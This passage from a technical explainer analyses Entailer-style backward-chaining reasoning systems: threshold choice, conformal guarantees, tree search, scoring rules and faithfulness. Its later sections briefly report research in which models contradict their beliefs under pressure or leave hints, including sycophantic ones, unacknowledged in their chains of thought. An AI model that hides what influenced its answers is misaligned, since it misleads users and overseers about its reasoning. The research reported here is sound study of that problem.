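A high threshold would have made the system quite reliable on the science questions while still letting it answer almost half of them, but no threshold was useful on the misconceptions. These are judgments of whole answers rather than premises, but they suggest that a threshold may miss premises that repeat popular misconceptions. Entailer's filter ought to catch such premises, even though its questions resemble those in ARC.

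A well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Phi-2, another of Phalod's models, had a calibration error of only 0.064 on ARC-Challenge, far better than Qwen's, but could keep only 7.3% of its answers at the 10% limit. TinyLlama's scores on TruthfulQA were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.363. Its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones, so a stricter threshold would have removed more of the right ones.

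The wording of the prompt can also matter. On TruthfulQA, changing the opening sentence of the self-check lowered the AUROC of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.620 to 0.548. Anyone who changes the model or the prompt should therefore set the threshold again. The largest model in either study had 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well calibrated the scores of today's leading models are.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

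What the best threshold is depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let A be the cost of accepting a false premise and R the cost of rejecting a true one. If a premise has probability p of being true, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right if accepting a false premise is as bad as rejecting a true one and the scores are accurate probabilities. If accepting a false premise is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9. If the scores are not accurate probabilities, this calculation gives the wrong threshold, and the builder has to find the right one from examples.

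The premises and steps used to set the threshold have to be new, because Entailer's scorer would look better than it is on those it was trained on. The builder should run the system on the kind of questions users will ask and collect the premises it proposes for both right and wrong answers, including premises that score below 0.5. People then label the premises as true or false and, separately, the steps as valid or invalid. For each possible threshold, the builder counts how many false premises are accepted and how many true ones are rejected.

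Suppose that people label 500 premises, and find 400 true and 100 false. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | True premises accepted | False premises accepted | Share of accepted premises that are false | Share of true premises lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 | 40 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 340 | 15 | 4.2% | 15% |
| 0.98 | 280 | 5 | 1.8% | 30% |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds, with 60 mistakes in all. If a false premise counts nine times as much, the weighted totals are 380, 195 and 165, and 0.98 is best. It is also the only one that meets the 3.3% limit for a three-item chain.

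Losing a true premise does less harm when the program has more alternatives. In their best configuration, Tafjord and colleagues sampled six candidate steps for the hypothesis but only one at each point lower in the tree. Suppose a strict threshold rejects half of all good steps. If all six candidates were good and their scores were independent, at least one would survive 98% of the time, while a good candidate lower in the tree would survive only half the time. Real samples resemble each other, so the difference will be smaller, but it is still a reason to set a stricter threshold for the hypothesis than for points lower in the tree.

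Premises and steps need separate thresholds, because the model may be better at judging one than the other. A builder who can tolerate faults in 10% of one-step chains could allow an error rate of 3% for each of the two premises and 4% for the step. The step scorer probably needs closer checking, because it approved bad steps in TeachMe and REFLEX uses a much steeper scale for steps.

The number of labels needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. To show with 95% confidence that accepted items are at least 96.6% reliable, a builder would need 87 accepted items with no errors. For 99.3%, it would take 427. Any error raises the number, and the test has to use different items from those used to set the threshold.

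The data used to set the threshold should also include premises from winning chains. The program picks the highest-scoring of several candidate chains, so it will tend to pick premises that the model overrates. If 3% of all the premises that pass the threshold are false, the percentage may be higher in the chains that users see.

A single threshold also makes no distinction between a premise the model is unsure about and one it confidently judges false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two thresholds. A statement counts as true if its probability is high enough, as false if the probability of its negation is high enough, and as neither if both fall short. "A belt buckle is magnetic" might well be neither, since some buckles are steel and some are brass. Similarly, REFLEX applies a soft constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but drops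 it when their scores are within 0.3 of each other. A system like Entailer could discard premises that score below 0.2, accept those above 0.95, and look for further support for those in between. The armor sentence could then still be used as a premise.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that provably limits the error rate on new examples, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. Their method splits an answer into claims and removes those with low confidence. It judges each claim separately, so it may remove a claim that a later claim depends on.

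Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, extended the method to chains of reasoning. They require every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. For mathematics problems, the procedure goes like this:

1. GPT-4 writes a solution and splits it into claims. GPT-4o then draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier ones it relies on.
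2. GPT-4 answers the same question five more times. A claim that appears in few of these answers gets a high risk score. In one version, the program also takes into account the risk of the claims that depend on it.
3. For each possible threshold, the program keeps the claims at or below that risk, then removes any claim that relies on one it has not kept. A higher threshold keeps everything that a lower one does, and possibly more.
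4. People find the lowest threshold at which the remaining claims contain an error or an unsupported step. This is the solution's failure point, r. If even the whole solution is sound, r is infinite.
5. The program uses the failure points of n labelled solutions to set one threshold for new ones.

Suppose a solution's four claims have risks of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the claim with risk 0.4 is wrong. At thresholds of 0 and 0.2, all the claims that remain are correct. At 0.4, the wrong claim is included, so r is 0.4.

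For the last step, let α be the error rate the user will tolerate. The program sorts the n values of 1 − r from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 99 labelled solutions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th value, which belongs to the tenth-lowest failure point. If that failure point is 0.4, the program uses the highest available threshold below 0.4 for each new solution. At most nine of the 99 labelled solutions would have failed at that setting. A new solution is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and it follows that

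$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the filtered solution is sound}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

In this example, the probability is between 90% and 91%.

An empty solution counts as sound, so a method could meet the target by deleting a large share of the claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also measured how many claims were kept. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions were sound when close to 80% of the claims were kept, and 85% were sound when nearly 90% were kept. Starting from filtered solutions also reduced GPT-4's errors. When it answered from scratch, 28% of its solutions had errors. When it completed solutions filtered at α = 0.1, about 11% did, compared with about 17% when the filter ignored the graph.

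The lower limit assumes only that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning they are like random draws from the same source. A threshold set on school science therefore has no guarantee for medicine. Even on school science, the guarantee is an average, so the system could meet it by doing well on electricity and badly on biology. "Sound" here means judged sound by the people who labelled the examples.

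The upper limit also requires that every unfiltered solution contain an error and that the graphs capture what each claim relies on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs and found them all good enough, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B were. They also assume that a claim that follows from some facts still follows when more correct facts are added. This is true in mathematics but not in everyday reasoning, where an extra fact can cancel an inference. Since the lower limit doesn't depend on the graphs, a failure here would probably make the filter remove more than it needs to.

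Judging every filtered version of a solution is slow, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labelling single claims and using the graph to work out which versions were sound. Errors in the graph can make the resulting labels wrong. On MATH, thresholds set with these labels still met the target when people judged the filtered solutions directly.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, adapted this approach to science questions and had the model rewrite a step whenever a checker found that it broke a physical law. They report that 91.7% of the reasoning was scientifically valid, against a target of 90%. But only 50.1% of the answers on the physics benchmark PhyX were right, barely more than DeepSeek-R1's 49.8%. They give two different scores for GPT-4 on that benchmark, so the comparison needs some caution.

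None of these systems chains backwards from a hypothesis, and deleting claims doesn't suit Entailer well, because a chain that loses a premise no longer supports its answer. But a builder could apply the same idea to whole chains. For each of 99 labelled questions, the builder records the proof score of the winning chain if that chain is faulty, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 90th value from the bottom, and the program shows a new chain only if its proof score is above the threshold. By the same ranking argument, the program will show a faulty chain for at most 10% of new questions. This works even if the errors are related and the scores are badly calibrated, and the builder needs no separate guarantee for each premise and step.

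The 10% is a share of all questions, including those for which the program shows no chain. If it shows a chain for only half of all questions, up to 20% of the chains that users see could be faulty.

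## Growing the tree and choosing the answer

After finding a good step for a hypothesis, Entailer also looks for support for that step's premises. A premise with a score of 0.90 limits the whole chain's score to at most 0.90, but an argument for that premise may score higher than the premise does by itself.

### The algorithm

Tafjord and colleagues describe the search as a procedure that calls itself. For a statement H, it goes like this:

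1. The model gives H a direct score, $s_d(H)$.
2. The model proposes k candidate steps. The program discards any with an item below 0.5, and keeps the one with the highest product of direct scores and entailment score.
3. The program compares the entailment score of that step with $s_d(H)$. If it is no higher, H becomes a leaf. A proof score is the entailment score multiplied by numbers no greater than 1, so this step could never beat the direct score.
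4. Otherwise, the program runs the same procedure on each premise, down to a depth limit. Premises at the limit keep their direct scores.
5. The program computes the proof score of H from the results:

$$s_r(H) = s_e \times \prod_i s(p_i), \qquad s(p_i) = \max\bigl(s_d(p_i),\, s_r(p_i)\bigr)$$

6. If $s_r(H)$ is higher than $s_d(H)$, H takes the proof score and the tree keeps the premises below it. If not, H keeps its direct score and the program discards everything below it.

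The only change from the one-step formula is that each premise now counts at its direct score or its proof score, whichever is higher.

The hypothesis at the root is an exception to steps 3 and 6. The program always expands it and always gives it the proof score, even if the direct score is higher. It does this for every answer option and returns the one with the highest proof score.

The published algorithm differs slightly from this description because it compares the proof score with the model's confidence in its verdict, which is 1 − $s_d$ for a statement the model judges false. This makes no difference inside the tree, because the filter has already removed every premise scored below 0.5.

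### A tree worked by hand

The belt buckle tree can serve as an example, with made-up scores. The hypothesis is "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle", and the best candidate step has these scores:

- "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic": 0.90
- "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals": 0.95
- entailment score: 0.92

The proof score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.787.

The program now tries to prove the first premise. The model proposes "Metal is sometimes magnetic" (0.99) and "A belt buckle is made of metal" (0.98), with an entailment score of 0.97. Since 0.97 is higher than 0.90, the program looks for support for these two statements as well. Suppose the best steps it finds for them have entailment scores of 0.96 and 0.95. Neither step could raise a statement's score above its direct score of 0.99 or 0.98, so both statements become leaves. The proof score of the first premise is then 0.99 ×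 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941. This is higher than 0.90, so the program keeps the expansion, and the root rises to 0.941 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.822.

For the second premise, the model proposes "A magnet will stick to magnetic materials" (0.98) and "A magnetic metal is a magnetic material" (0.99), with an entailment score of 0.96. That is just above the second premise's direct score of 0.95, so the program continues. If it can't improve the score of either new premise, the product is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.931. This is below 0.95, so the program prunes the expansion and the second premise keeps its direct score.

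The root's score stays at 0.822. It could not have risen above 0.92, the entailment score of the root's own step, however well the program proved the premises.

An expansion replaces one score with a product of three, so each new score has to be higher than the one it helps replace. To beat a direct score of 0.95, three equal scores must each be above 0.983. To beat 0.6, they only need to be above 0.843. The tree therefore tends to grow where the model's confidence is low. Tafjord and colleagues give the example of "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", which the model already rates as true with high confidence. Splitting it into two statements about mass doesn't obviously make it easier to judge, so as a premise it would probably stay a leaf.

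With a depth limit of 3, the 500 proofs for the OBQA test questions included 162 of depth 1, 232 of depth 2 and 106 of depth 3. So in about two thirds of them, at least one premise had a proof that scored higher than the premise's direct score. The gain may have been tiny, since any improvement is enough to keep an expansion. A builder who wants shorter chains could require a minimum gain, say 0.02.

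### Disbelieved premises and disbelieved answers

If the model disbelieves a premise, the filter drops it before the program can look for support, but if the model disbelieves the hypothesis, the hypothesis's direct score plays no part in choosing the answer.

An answer that the model rates as false when asked directly can therefore win. Suppose the model gives a suit of armor a direct score of 0.3 and a rubber boot 0.4, so direct answering would choose the boot. If the best chain scores 0.92 for the armor and 0.2 for the boot, Entailer chooses the armor, although the model would output "no" if asked whether armor conducts. The method is meant to allow such reversals, but the user then sees premises the model rates as true supporting an answer it rates as false.

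The rule can also lead to a wrong answer. A fact like the one about Jupiter may have a direct score of 0.99 but no proof above 0.7, because there is nothing simpler to derive it from. A wrong answer with a chain at 0.75 would then beat it. The program could let the direct score overrule the chain in such cases, but then the chain would no longer be the reason for the answer.

A proof score of 0 means only that the program has no proof of a statement, whereas a direct score of 0 means that the model is certain the statement is false. To conclude that a statement is false, a program has to prove its negation. Tafjord and colleagues sketch a dialogue in which the system tries to prove both that a magnet can attract a penny and that it can't, and reports the better proof. The prompt in *Prove What You Can* sets up both goals explicitly. For "A or B", the model has to support A or B to answer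 "True", and both "not A" and "not B" to answer "False". If it can do neither, it answers "Uncertain".

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses three verdicts. Its method reasons backwards from a hypothesis, using premises supplied with the problem. At each step, the model derives a new statement. The program returns "True" if the premises support that statement and "False" if they contradict it. Otherwise, it continues from the new statement, and it returns "Unknown" if it reaches the step limit.

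Contradicting a statement that the model generates justifies the verdict "False" only if the hypothesis implies that statement. Suppose the hypothesis is that a magnet will stick to a certain buckle, and the model suggests that the buckle is made of iron. A supplied premise that the buckle is made of nickel would contradict the suggestion but wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a magnet sticks to nickel too. A proof instead needs a statement that implies the hypothesis, so a program that uses one loop for both proof and refutation has to keep track of which kind of statement it has.

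Li and colleagues also have the model rewrite the flawed part of the reasoning, whereas Entailer discards a bad step and relies on another sample.

For a multiple-choice question, the program only has to rank the options, so treating "no proof" as "false" does little harm unless the program can't prove any of them. NELLIE gives no answer in that case, and Weir and colleagues count the question as wrong.

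### How many steps to sample, and how many to keep

Sampling more candidate steps makes it more likely that a true hypothesis gets a good proof, but also that a false one gets a bad proof that passes the filter. Suppose a bad step for a false hypothesis passes 10% of the time. With six independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A four-choice question has three false hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them gets a proof is 85%.

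Suppose also that a candidate step for the true hypothesis passes 60% of the time:

| | One try each | Six tries each |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis has a chain | 60% | 99.6% |
| At least one false hypothesis has a chain | 27% | 85% |
| Only the true hypothesis has a chain | 44% | 15% |

With one try, the filter often settles the question, but the right answer has no chain in 40% of cases. Six tries almost always produce a chain for the right answer, but that chain usually has to outscore a rival. Extra tries therefore help only if the scores are good enough to tell the chains apart. In Entailer's tests, six candidates at the root gave slightly better accuracy than one.

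Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how good the scores have to be. They studied beam search, in which a model writes several possible next steps of a solution and a program keeps those with the best scores. In their simplified case, one of n candidates is right and the rest are wrong. The right one is better by an amount Δ, and each score includes random noise with standard deviation σ. The best-scoring wrong candidate is likely to be one that got lucky, and its expected advantage from luck is about

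$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

This grows with n. It overtakes the real difference Δ when n passes

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is two candidates if Δ equals σ, eight if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows far more sampling.

Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions with three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the widest search, the program chose four partial solutions from 16 at each step. When it scored them by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and hardly changed for Qwen. With a scorer trained to judge steps, accuracy rose by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

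Entailer's scorer also learned from labelled steps, so the second result is the closer comparison. The formula is too pessimistic for Entailer, because the right answer gets as many tries as each wrong one and can also benefit from luck, though luck helps a wrong answer more. For example, if the right answer already has a chain scoring 0.9, five more samples can add at most 0.1, while a wrong answer with no chain might go from 0 to 0.8.

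After sampling, Entailer keeps only one step for each statement and discards the others before trying to prove their premises, which can rule out the best tree. In the belt buckle example, the program kept a step with a product of 0.787. Suppose another candidate had premises at 0.60 and 0.99 and an entailment score of 0.98, for a product of 0.582. If the program could have proved the weaker premise at 0.95, the product would have risen to 0.92, but it would already have discarded that step.

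A search can avoid this by going back to try another proof. The algorithm in *ReEfBench* (2026), which looks for proofs from supplied premises, lists the possible ways of proving a statement and tries those with the fewest intermediate statements first. If it can't prove one of the intermediate statements, it moves on to the next way. It also keeps track of the statements it is still proving and doesn't use any of them in their own proofs.

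Entailer's algorithm has no such check against circular proofs, although its scoring rule excludes some of them. Inside the tree, a premise that repeats its conclusion word for word has the same direct score, so it can't raise that score, but a paraphrase might. If the model gives a statement a direct score of 0.90 and a paraphrase of it 0.93, then a step with the paraphrase, another premise at 0.99 and an entailment score of 0.99 has a product of 0.91, and the program keeps it. At the root, the program keeps even exact repeats, in which case the proof score mostly repeats the direct score.

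Keeping several steps at once takes less computation than going back. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analysed what happens when a program builds a mathematics solution by always keeping the top-scoring partial solution. A single overrated dead end is enough to ruin that search, whereas a program that keeps w partial solutions loses all the good ones only if w dead ends outscore them. The paper's method keeps a set that balances high scores with variety, so that near-copies of one overrated solution don't fill all the places. It improved on ordinary score-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, with no further training.

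*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses steps partly by chance. Its program draws one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability based on its score, so a step that scores 0.9 is usually accepted but isn't always chosen over one that scores 0.8. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favoring those with high scores. It builds several solutions this way and takes the most common answer.

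The score in their method estimates both whether the step is correct and whether a solution that continues from it is likely to reach the right answer. They added the second estimate because a correct step can be useless. For example, a model that merely restates the problem makes no mistakes, so it gets a high score for correctness. Entailer has the same weakness, since a premise that restates the hypothesis entails it perfectly.

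All three studies concern solutions written forwards, one step after another. In a backward search, keeping several steps would take more computation, because each has its own premises to prove. Keeping two or three at the root and one elsewhere might be a reasonable compromise, but Tafjord and colleagues did not test it.

### Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest

NELLIE scores a proof by its weakest part, not by a product. Applied to the belt buckle tree, the two rules give different results:

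| | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Root, before any expansion | 0.787 | 0.90 |
| Root, after proving the first premise | 0.822 | 0.92 |
| Expansion of the second premise (direct score 0.95) | 0.931, pruned | 0.96, kept |

Under the lowest-score rule, an expansion only needs every item to score higher than the statement the expansion supports, so Entailer would prune less and grow larger trees. But keeping the second expansion wouldn't raise the root's score, because the entailment score of 0.92 is now the lowest.

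The rules can also rank chains differently. A chain with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 has a product of 0.729, and one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 has a product of 0.784. The second chain ranks higher by product, but the first ranks higher by lowest score. Under the lowest-score rule, a chain whose lowest score is 0.80 also ranks the same whether one item or five have that score.

If the root step's scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92 were accurate probabilities, the chance that all three items are right would be between 0.77, if no two errors occurred together, and 0.90, if the errors overlapped as much as possible. Taking the lowest score as the estimate therefore gives the top of this range, and multiplying the scores gives 0.787, which is near the bottom.

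Fadeeva and colleagues also multiply scores, but each of their scores estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The product therefore estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct, even if the errors are related. Entailer scores each premise separately, so this reasoning does not justify its product.

Multiplying scores also penalises longer proofs, which taking the lowest score doesn't. This does little harm in Entailer, where a premise can always fall back on its direct score and a deeper tree never scores lower than the shallower one it replaced. NELLIE has no such fallback and must keep breaking statements down until it reaches recorded facts, so multiplying would give a correct answer a low score just because it took many steps to reach those facts.

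### When to stop

Entailer stops at statements the model strongly affirms, even if they are false. NELLIE stops only when a text in its collection entails the statement. In the main experiments, these texts are science facts from WorldTree.

NELLIE first searches the collection for the 15 facts most similar to the statement, and checks whether any of them entails it. It also treats the text of the question as a fact, apart from its last sentence, so a proof can rest on details of the situation described there. If nothing matches, a model proposes pairs of premises in three ways:

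- It writes 40 pairs freely, much as Entailer does.
- It writes another 40 with a template for the first premise, such as "___ is a kind of ___". The templates come from the kinds of fact that people used to explain similar training questions.
- For the last 40, the program fixes the first premise as a fact from the collection, and the model writes only the second.

About 100 pairs are left after the program removes duplicates. It then discards those that fail its entailment models or its self-check, and looks for a pair in which both premises already match recorded facts. It breaks the premises down further only if it finds no such pair. It abandons any branch that can no longer beat the best proof so far, and it stops at five levels, ten proofs or 180 seconds for each answer option.

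Finding a good argument is much easier when its leaves don't all have to be in a given collection. Suppose that one in five sensible premises has a match in the collection. Then both premises of a pair match one time in 25, and all four leaves of a two-level tree match one time in 625. This is why NELLIE has to consider so many more candidates than Entailer. Fixing the first premise helps so much because only the second then needs a match, which raises the chance for a pair from one in 25 to one in five.

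Even so, the search often fails. When Weir and colleagues examined 136 of NELLIE's wrong answers, the most common cause was that it had found no proof of the right answer.

NELLIE also uses the model's judgments of truth, but only to reject premises, which still need support from the collection. Its self-check discards a pair if the model gives either premise a direct score below 0.5. The check applies even to a first premise copied from the collection, so the program can discard a recorded fact because the model wrongly gives it a low score.

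TreeWise, the successor to NELLIE presented in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, can use Wikipedia instead of a tidy list of facts. Wikipedia's sentences are rarely worded like premises, so a model first reads the retrieved passages and writes up to 30 plain statements that follow from them. It then proposes ways to break down the hypothesis using those statements. The search therefore runs forwards from the sources as well as backwards from the hypothesis.

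NELLIE wasted time proving the same statement in different words. TreeWise compares each new statement with earlier ones and reuses the earlier work if it finds a paraphrase. It works through the tree level by level and expands up to 80 statements, with about 40 candidates for each, or about 3,200 in total. It can stop sooner if it has a proof and no remaining branch could score higher.

In formal mathematics, a program can stop at a checked proof, which is firmer than a belief or a matching text. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, a model sketches a proof with gaps, and the system treats each gap as a new theorem to prove in the same way. A proof checker has to accept every piece. The default limit is 20 levels. Under Entailer's scoring, a chain of 20 steps with an entailment score of 0.95 at each step could score no more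 than 0.36. Depth doesn't lower confidence in a checked proof, because every piece that passes the checker is correct.

### Microtheories: a collection written by a model

NELLIE's stopping rule needs a collection of facts such as WorldTree, which people wrote by hand at considerable expense. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) had a model write the collection instead. They use "microtheory" to mean a list of a model's core statements about a topic.

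GPT-4 was given a set of training questions and listed facts that would support the correct answers. A filter removed sentences about particular people or things in a question, such as "the man is running". For 854 school science questions, this left 20,561 facts. Removing paraphrases and any fact that another one entailed reduced the number to 8,722.

Many of these facts were still of little use, so TreeWise tried to prove the correct answer to each training question from the list and recorded which facts appeared as leaves. More than half never appeared in a proof. Choosing the facts that appeared most often can select redundant ones, since two versions of Newton's second law would both rank highly although a proof needs only one. Weir and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the set that covered as many complete proofs as possible, and the set that covered the largest share of each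 proof.

On new science questions, TreeWise could prove 84% of the correct answers using Wikipedia alone, and 92% when all the generated facts were added. About three quarters of the support then came from those facts. Accuracy rose from 69% to 78% with all the facts, and to 73% with a selection of 1,000. Adding a random selection of 100 could lower accuracy, because irrelevant facts misdirected the search.

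The leaves of these trees are again largely a model's own statements, so a microtheory gives less independent support than WorldTree does. But the facts in a microtheory exist before anyone asks the question, so a person can read and correct them once, and every later proof will use the corrected version. Nobody can check Entailer's premises in advance, because it writes new ones for each question.

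The trees also mix two models. GPT-4 generated the facts, and a tuned version of ChatGPT judged the steps. A chain therefore shows which facts GPT-4 generated, not which ones the tuned ChatGPT would judge true.

The approach works best where a few principles answer many questions. Weir and colleagues estimated that it would take about 940 training questions for a list to contain at least one highly relevant fact for 90% of new school science questions. For medical exams, which ask about many rare conditions that have little in common, it would take about 8,950.

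### Running time

On a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, Entailer took about 80 seconds to answer a four-choice question at depth 1 and about 360 seconds with a depth limit of 3. With six candidates at the root and one at each lower point, a full tree of depth 3 has at most 12 candidates per hypothesis, compared with six at depth 1. The time grew proportionally more than the number of candidates, perhaps because a GPU can generate the six root candidates together but can generate each lower one only after the step above it is complete.

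Someone using a hosted model can make many calls at once, which shortens the wait without changing the number of calls or the cost. Suppose that proposing a step takes 2 seconds and scoring an item takes half a second. Four full trees of depth 3 need 48 proposals and 144 scores, which would take 168 seconds if run one at a time. Only the levels have to run in order, because the four hypotheses are independent of each other, as are the candidates for one statement and the two premises of a step. With enough parallel calls, each level takes one round of proposals and one of scoring, so the whole search takes about 7.5 seconds.

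Parallel calls also let the model sample more widely with little added time. Sampling sixty candidates at the root would take hardly longer than sampling six, so the limits on sampling would be the quality of the scores and the price of the calls. Each extra level of depth would still add 2.5 seconds in this example.

NELLIE also reduces the number of calls by storing the model's outputs, so it never sends the same query twice. TreeWise does so by putting all the candidate steps for a statement into one prompt and having the model score them together. With GPT-4 as the judge, scoring steps together made little difference to the quality of the judgments. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives extra weight to not accepting bad steps, the score went from 59 to 56 on science questions and from 53 to 54 on questions about Wikipedia articles.

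Fadeeva and colleagues draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first good one. This also saves calls, but each draw has to wait until the previous candidate has been judged. A developer who pays per call might accept that delay for easy questions, where the first candidate is often good enough.

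## Testing the claim that the chains are faithful and truthful

Tafjord and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if the answer follows from it and the program chose the answer because of it. They call it "truthful" if the model affirms the chain's premises and steps when asked. Neither word means that the premises are true, or that the model computed its scores by reasoning as the chain does, though readers who know the words from other work may well expect both.

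### What the words mean elsewhere

In research on explaining language models, an explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately describes the reasoning that produced an output. Two short sentences can hardly describe everything that an 11-billion-parameter network does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness in this sense should be a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict.

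"Truthful" usually means that statements match the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Entailer's use of "truthful" is therefore much closer to "honest". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many supposed tests of honesty measured accuracy.

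*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as a test with more than 1,500 examples that elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. Entailer does something similar but applies the pressure first. A request for premises that show a rabbit has six legs is a kind of pressure, since no true premises can show this. The program then prompts the model with a neutral question about each premise and takes the answer as the model's belief.

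A chain can be truthful in Entailer's sense but false. In one case, Entailer concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together. Its premises were that a desert contains little water, and that as water decreases, plants are forced closer together to conserve it. The second premise is false, but the model judged it true.

A chain can also be true without being truthful. Suppose a model affirms "Copper is magnetic" but, after a user corrects it, explains that a magnet won't attract a copper pan because copper is not magnetic. This chain is true, but it isn't truthful if the model still affirms "Copper is magnetic" whenever the correction is absent from its context, because the premise came from the user rather than from what the model affirms by itself.

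### Faithful to the system, not to the model

The selection rule makes Entailer faithful as a whole system. The program always returns the option with the best proof score, so if it returned the armor, the armor's chain outscored the others. This follows from how the program works, so we don't need an experiment to establish it.

The displayed chain is still only part of the reason for the choice of answer, which also depends on the scores of the competing chains. An armor chain that scores 0.92 beats a boot chain that scores 0.2, but it would have lost to a boot chain that scored 0.95. A full explanation would include the losing chains.

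The guarantee also doesn't cover how the model produces its scores. The model might give the armor step 0.95 because it inferred that a metal object must conduct, or because it was already biased towards the conclusion, and the chain would look the same either way. Kassner and colleagues concede this about REFLEX, calling its explanations faithful to the overall system's prediction but making no claim about how the language model inside it reasons.

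Models sometimes answer a different question from the one in the prompt. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. The models were often judging whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% across four common ways of stating a belief.

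That study is about users' beliefs, but scoring a step can lead to the same confusion. The model may judge whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it would follow from the premises. The entailment score would then be little more than a second direct score for the hypothesis. Entailer's training should discourage this, because it included valid steps to false conclusions, such as that a rabbit has six legs. A prompted model may need an explicit instruction to judge only whether the conclusion follows.

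One model's related judgments can also be inconsistent. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," an example of Moore's paradox. When the models rated what an imagined speaker might say, most judged that she would assert only what she believed. When they had to infer her situation from her words, they did not apply that rule consistently. With reasoning switched on, they accepted between 27% and 58%, depending on the model family, of the situations in which, by their own ratings, she would not have said the sentence. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a known rule about the paradox. Entailer also depends on separate judgments being consistent with each other.

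Written reasoning in recent models often leaves out what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint in their chains of thought:

| Type of hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% |
| Grader | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 79.4% |

The models were least open about the first two types, which appealed to earlier answers or expert opinion.

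Entailer has an advantage here because its program chooses an answer only by the scores, whereas a chain of thought need not determine the answer that follows it. But a hint could still affect the scores. If the scoring input includes the question, and the question mentions that a professor favors the rubber boot, the boot's premises might score higher without any sign of the hint in the chain.

### How combining the scores loses faithfulness

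Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that takes the more confident of the direct and chain-based answers. Suppose a question asks for the largest planet, and the scores are these:

| Hypothesis | Direct score | Proof score |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter is the largest planet | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Saturn is the largest planet | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Entailer would choose Saturn, and its chain would be the real reason for the mistake. The combined version would choose Jupiter because of the direct score. It could still display Jupiter's chain, but that chain scored lower than Saturn's and had no part in the choice.

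In the experiments, the combined version chose an answer other than the one with the best proof on 84 of 500 OBQA questions (16.8%) and 79 of 557 QuaRTz questions (14.2%).

These figures probably understate the loss. If Jupiter's proof had scored 0.80, Jupiter would also have had the best proof, but the direct score of 0.99 would still have determined the answer. To count such cases, an evaluator needs a record of which score determined each answer. A system could also show users which score was decisive, by presenting a chain as the reason only when it was the proof score. Since the combination brought no significant gain in accuracy, Tafjord and colleagues had little reason to prefer it.

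### Whether "yes" amounts to a belief

The chains are guaranteed to be truthful only in the sense that the model gave each premise and step a score of at least 0.5 under one wording. On a common view in philosophy, which Tafjord and colleagues mention, an agent believes something if it acts as if it were true, and answering "yes" is only one way of doing that.

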